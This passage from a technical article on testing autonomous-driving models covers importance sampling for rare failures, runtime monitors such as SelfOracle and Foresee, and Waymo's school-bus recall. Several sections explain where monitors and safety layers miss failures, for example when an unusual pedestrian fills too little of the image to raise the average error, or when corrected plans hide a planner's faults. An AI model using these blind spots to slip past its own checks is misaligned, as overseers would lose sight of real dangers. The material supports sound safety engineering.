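Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars on one trip in 100,000, and the tested car hits the child in 10 percent of these cases. The failure rate is then one in a million trips. If the tester simulates *N* randomly sampled trips, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(*N* × 0.000001) of the rate itself. To reduce the error to 10 percent of the rate, the tester would need 100 million simulated trips.

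With importance sampling, the tester could have a child run out in half of all runs. In 2,000 runs this happens about 1,000 times, and the car hits the child about 100 times. Each of these failures has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002, so

estimate = (1/2,000) × 100 × 0.00002 = 0.000001

The standard error is again about 10 percent of the rate, after 2,000 runs instead of 100 million.

The method can fail badly if the proposal distribution leaves out a cause of failure. Suppose the same car also fails to recognise a trailer standing across its lane. Such a trailer appears on one trip in 100,000, and the car hits it 40 percent of the time. This adds four failures per million trips, raising the true rate to five per million. If the other half of the tester's runs are ordinary trips, the probability that a given run includes a trailer is 0.000005. The chance of at least one trailer collision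 in 2,000 runs is about 0.4 percent.

In the other 99.6 percent of such studies, the estimate stays near one in a million, a fifth of the true rate, and the calculated standard error looks small. In the rare study with a trailer collision, that single failure has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about one in a thousand, 200 times the true rate. The estimator is correct on average over many studies, but a tester normally runs only one.

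Testers can solve this problem if they know about the trailers. If a quarter of the runs include a child and another quarter a trailer, 2,000 runs produce about 50 collisions with children and 200 with trailers. Each collision has a weight of 0.00004, so the estimate is five in a million. Fuzzing and importance sampling therefore complement each other, because a broad search can find kinds of failure that the tester then includes in the proposal distribution. The estimate will still omit any kind that the search doesn't find and the tester doesn't think of.

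The calculation also depends on *p*, the frequency of each situation in traffic. If children run into the road ten times as often as the tester assumed, the car will hit them ten times as often as estimated. The tester can discover this mistake only by observing real traffic, not by running more simulations.

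## Failures detected while driving and on public roads

Tests before release cover only the dangers that a person or a search program has included. Other dangers first appear while the car is driving. A monitor in the car may detect them in time, and records from many cars can reveal a pattern that a single drive wouldn't show.

### An alarm for unfamiliar images

SelfOracle is an early monitor for end-to-end driving models, which Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested in a simulator. It doesn't examine the driving model at all. It measures how much the camera image differs from the images in the training data, on the assumption that the model drives worse in unfamiliar surroundings. It works in five steps:

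1. A person drives in ordinary conditions, and an autoencoder trains on the recorded images. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. It becomes good at rebuilding the kinds of images it has trained on and does worse on others.
2. For each training image, a program calculates the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
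3. The program fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these errors.
4. The developer chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms in ordinary driving, *ε*. The threshold is the error that the fitted distribution exceeds with probability *ε*.
5. While the car drives, the monitor averages the error over the last few images, so that a single odd image has little effect. If the average exceeds the threshold, it raises an alarm.

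In one of the paper's examples, the fitted distribution has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15 / 392 = 0.038. For *ε* = 1 percent, the threshold is 0.065, so the alarm goes off when the autoencoder's reconstruction error exceeds about 1.7 times the average.

Stocco and colleagues trained three steering networks on three tracks in ordinary conditions, then added darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a success only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With *ε* at 5 percent, the best version of SelfOracle predicted 405 of 526 such failures (77 percent).

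Only 28 percent of the monitor's alarms in the altered conditions came before a failure, although many of the others may have been reasonable responses to bad weather. In ordinary conditions, the alarm went off in 4.6 percent of the three-second windows that contained no failure. The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent alongside the 77 percent, which doesn't match its detailed results. With *ε* at 1 percent, the false-alarm rate in ordinary conditions fell to 0.2 percent, but the monitor predicted only 56 percent of the failures.

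The test conditions also suited the method. Rain and darkness change the whole image, and the simulator increased them gradually, so an alarm could come early simply because the weather was bad. Stocco and colleagues make a similar point about their finding that predictions still worked six seconds ahead. They also analysed recorded drives and did not test whether an alarm could bring the car to a safe stop.

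### Failures in familiar surroundings

SelfOracle can miss a failure in a familiar-looking scene because it doesn't check the driving model's plan. If one model plans to brake and another plans to accelerate on the same image, the reconstruction error is the same for both. Stocco and colleagues did not test this weakness, but it follows from the method.

Many hidden failures happen in such scenes. LEAD's red-light violations happened in clear daylight. In the LaWanle turns, the cars were typically within half a metre of the human driver's path when the model made its first bad plan, so the camera view probably resembled one in the training data.

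Averaging over the whole image can also hide a large error on a small but important object. If an unusual pedestrian covers 0.5 percent of the image and the autoencoder reconstructs those pixels with ten times the usual error, the average error rises by 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 percent. The threshold in the example requires a rise of about 70 percent. A harmless change in lighting could raise the average error much more than the pedestrian does.

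### Using near misses to choose the next test

The movements of nearby road users can provide a warning even when the images look ordinary. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* uses this information to decide where to test. Its tool, Foresee, starts from simulated drives that ended without a failure and looks for moments when a small change might have caused one:

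1. It finds vehicles that came within 10 metres of the car and pedestrians who came within 50 metres.
2. It checks whether their paths crossed the car's. If they didn't, it varies the car's speed and turning slightly and checks whether any of the resulting paths passes within 2 metres.
3. It ranks these moments by the risk of a collision.
4. It cuts out a few seconds around the riskiest moments and simulates several variants of each. A variant might replace a nearby vehicle with a different model or change its steering.

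The researchers tested two end-to-end models, InterFuser and TransFuser, in CARLA. They took up to four moments from each drive, cut out the ten seconds around each and ran four variants. For comparison, they chose moments at random or by SelfOracle's reconstruction error. The table shows the average number of collisions over three repetitions.

| How the moments were chosen | InterFuser | TransFuser | Total |
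|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.7 | 20.7 | 53.3 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
| Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 | 122.0 |

Foresee found 38 percent more collisions than SelfOracle and 129 percent more than random choice. Most of this advantage came from the InterFuser driving model. For TransFuser, the difference between Foresee and random choice was very small relative to the variation.

The researchers also ran variants around every second of InterFuser's drives. This exhaustive search found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours, while Foresee found about 94 in 6.4 hours. Foresee found about four times as many collisions per hour but missed 60 percent of those the exhaustive search found. It is a good way to use limited computing time, but a drive with no risky moment by Foresee's definition may still contain a hidden failure.

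The paper's 34 percent collision rate for InterFuser is easy to misread because it counts collisions per risky moment, and each moment has four variants. Across both models, 6.7 percent of the simulated variants ended in a collision, and about three quarters of these were side collisions with other vehicles. The published categories do not separate crashes the ego vehicle could have avoided from those in which the altered vehicle steered into it.

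Some collisions developed from moments when the time to collision was above 30 seconds, so a simple alarm based on that measure would have missed them. Foresee's more detailed forecast is harder to use in a real car, because the simulator supplies the exact positions of all road users, while a car can only estimate them. A company could still apply the idea to recorded drives and turn near misses into simulated tests.

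### Safety layers that hide the planner's mistakes

A safety layer checks a model's plan before the car carries it out and replaces the plan if it looks dangerous. An end-to-end system can include one, as InterFuser does. Guan and colleagues list safety assurance during driving among the field's open problems.

In *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of the company STATE16, one common form of safety layer selects the allowed action closest to the one the model proposed. What it allows can depend on a stopping distance:

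stopping distance = *vτ* + *v*² / (2*a*) + margin

Here *v* is the speed, *τ* the reaction time and *a* the braking deceleration. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, a braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a margin of 2 metres, needs 2.5 + 8.3 + 2 = 12.8 metres. If an obstacle is 12 metres ahead and the model plans to keep its speed, the safety layer should brake.

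The calculation is only as accurate as the measured distance to the obstacle. In Or's example, a warehouse robot's map is out of date, so a blocked aisle appears free and the safety check approves a dangerous movement. In a car, a safety layer that uses the same object detector as the planner may miss the same trailer.

When the safety layer does work, it can hide how bad the original plans are. In NeuroNCAP, for example, path correction prevented most of UniAD's collisions with stationary vehicles. Testing only the corrected version would not have shown how often the network's own plans led to a crash.

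A hidden fault can also grow without causing a noticeable rise in crashes. Suppose a planner makes 10 dangerous plans in 10,000 junctions and the safety layer corrects 98 percent of them. The expected number of crashes is 0.2. If an update makes the planner produce four times as many dangerous plans, the expected number rises to only 0.8, and there is still a 45 percent chance of no crash in the next 10,000 junctions. But interventions rise from about 10 to about 39, which is hard to miss if someone counts them.

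A log of interventions is therefore useful even when every passenger arrives safely. Or's review proposes recording the observations, the planned action, the system's estimate of its surroundings, the constraints and evidence it used, the decision and any replacement action. If the log also includes the software version, engineers can see whether an update made interventions more frequent. They can also rerun the scene in a simulator with the safety layer switched off to check whether the original plan would have caused a crash. Some interventions will be unnecessary, because a cautious layer also rejects safe plans.

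### Waymo and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

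The recall report doesn't state whether Waymo trained the system end to end. It describes a change to prediction that affected a separate yielding feature, which could fit a modular system or an end-to-end model with recognisable parts. The case still shows how a deployed system can develop a dangerous fault in one specific condition, but it is not evidence of how often end-to-end models fail. A test that ended when the car stopped for the bus would have missed this fault.

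Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus, but Waymo recognised its significance only later. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. By 14 November, there had been 12 citations but no collisions related to the fault. The recall report does not give the number of events it took to identify the pattern.

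People outside Waymo had also noticed its cars passing stopped school buses. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to the document that opened it, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Austin, Texas, cameras on the buses recorded the violations. In a letter, the city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), counted 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 per week.

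Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the software across its fleet so that a car no longer gives priority to getting out of another vehicle's way when it should remain stopped for a school bus. Five of Austin's 19 violations happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

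Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it planned to file a recall for the fix. Waymo filed one on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. It declined the Austin district's request to suspend its service around schools.

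### The same violation with a different cause

On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the update, a Waymo car without passengers passed another school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

It was a clear day, and the school bus had its lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past.

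The immediate cause was therefore a person's wrong answer, not the fault described in the recall report. The car had requested help at the right moment, but the person meant to provide an additional safeguard gave it false information. A runtime monitor's warning could also fail if the person or program receiving it responds badly.

An engineer who counted only illegal passes would group this event with those from the autumn, but correcting the software's yielding rule would not prevent a wrong answer from an assistant. The original fix may even have worked as intended, and the remaining violations may have had other causes. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January event or of the similar ones in Austin.

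Five human drivers also passed the bus. That makes Waymo's comparison with human drivers more plausible, but one scene isn't enough to establish it. Even if Waymo's cars did better than human drivers on average, that wouldn't excuse a fault the company could correct in every car.

### Did the correction work?

Violations continued after the recall. The Austin district had documented 23 by late January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the new software, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

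This shows that the update did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and almost a year has passed since then. If 40 incidents had occurred in those nine weeks and 60 in the following year, 60 percent would have come after the correction, even though the weekly rate would have fallen by about three quarters. The actual rates are unknown because the total number of incidents is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

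Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. In autumn 2025, it received 12 in about seven weeks, a rate that would produce more than 30 in 20 weeks of school. The absence of citations therefore suggests a real improvement, unless the police or the districts changed how they handled violations. It doesn't prove that no car passed a bus, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it.

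NHTSA's count and Waymo's statement can both be true, because most of the later incidents may have happened between November 2025 and March 2026, before further changes took effect. The recall query is still open, and NHTSA has not concluded that the correction was inadequate.

### What fleet records find and miss

A large fleet encounters rare conditions much sooner than a small group of test cars. Suppose a condition occurs on one trip in 100,000. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each make 20 trips a day would encounter it about every two days, while ten test cars driving as often would take an average of 500 days. But a person or program still has to recognise that the car behaved wrongly.

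Crash reports are a poor way to find dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused a crash. A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation based on one such report, after a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The document opening the investigation doesn't establish whether the car made a mistake or whether a careful driver could have avoided the collision.

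The school-bus violations caused no collisions, so crash reports could not reveal them. Video recorded by people outside the company was important in detecting them. Austin's buses had cameras that detected passing vehicles, which served as an independent test oracle for this one offence. Most traffic situations have no such camera. If a car passes a cyclist too closely and nobody complains, the event may stay unexamined in the company's logs.

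Companies can search their logs for hard braking, safety-layer interventions, requests for remote help or sudden changes in how often an event occurs. The results depend on what engineers decide to count. A search for hard braking would have missed a Waymo car that slowed gently to 5 mph and then drove on while a nearby bus still had its stop arm out. A search for cars moving near an extended stop arm would have found it, but only if the system had recognised the stop arm or an engineer had checked the video.

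Shadow running can find some faults before a new model controls a car. The new model receives live sensor data and makes plans while the existing software or a human continues to drive. Engineers examine the moments when the new model's plan differs from what the car did. If the existing software waited behind a school bus and the new model planned to drive on, the difference would warn engineers of a possible fault.

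Shadow running is an open-loop test on live data, so the new model never has to deal with the results of its own plans. It would therefore be much better at finding a wrong decision about a bus than at finding the small heading errors that caused many of LaWanle's failed turns. It also misses mistakes that the old and new software share.

Adding miles helps only if they include the condition that causes the failure, so it also matters when a company collects the data. During the summer holidays, even a very large fleet meets few school buses with their stop arms out. Waymo's faulty release was dated 20 August, near the start of the school year, but the recall report does not describe how the company had tested it.

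### What standards and approval rules require

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no component has broken, such as when a camera system can't recognise an unusual object. It divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and test whether the changes work. They also have to search for unknown ones and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The standard calls for monitoring after release because a scenario may become known only when a customer's car encounters it. It doesn't set a universal mileage or failure rate that would prove a system safe.

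A company can use targeted search, random tests and road data to support its safety case. Because neither a search nor a set of failure-free test drives can rule out further failures, the safety case should state which conditions the evidence covers and how much the software has changed since the tests.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that an active system not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety processes as well as test results, and the manufacturer must monitor incidents after approval. The collision requirement is hard to apply to an unknown scenario, because people can disagree about whether the developer should have foreseen it.

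The United States relies more on action after release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls. Waymo filed its recall because of a safety defect, after its cars had passed school buses on public roads. Its recall report to NHTSA lists no violated federal safety standard.
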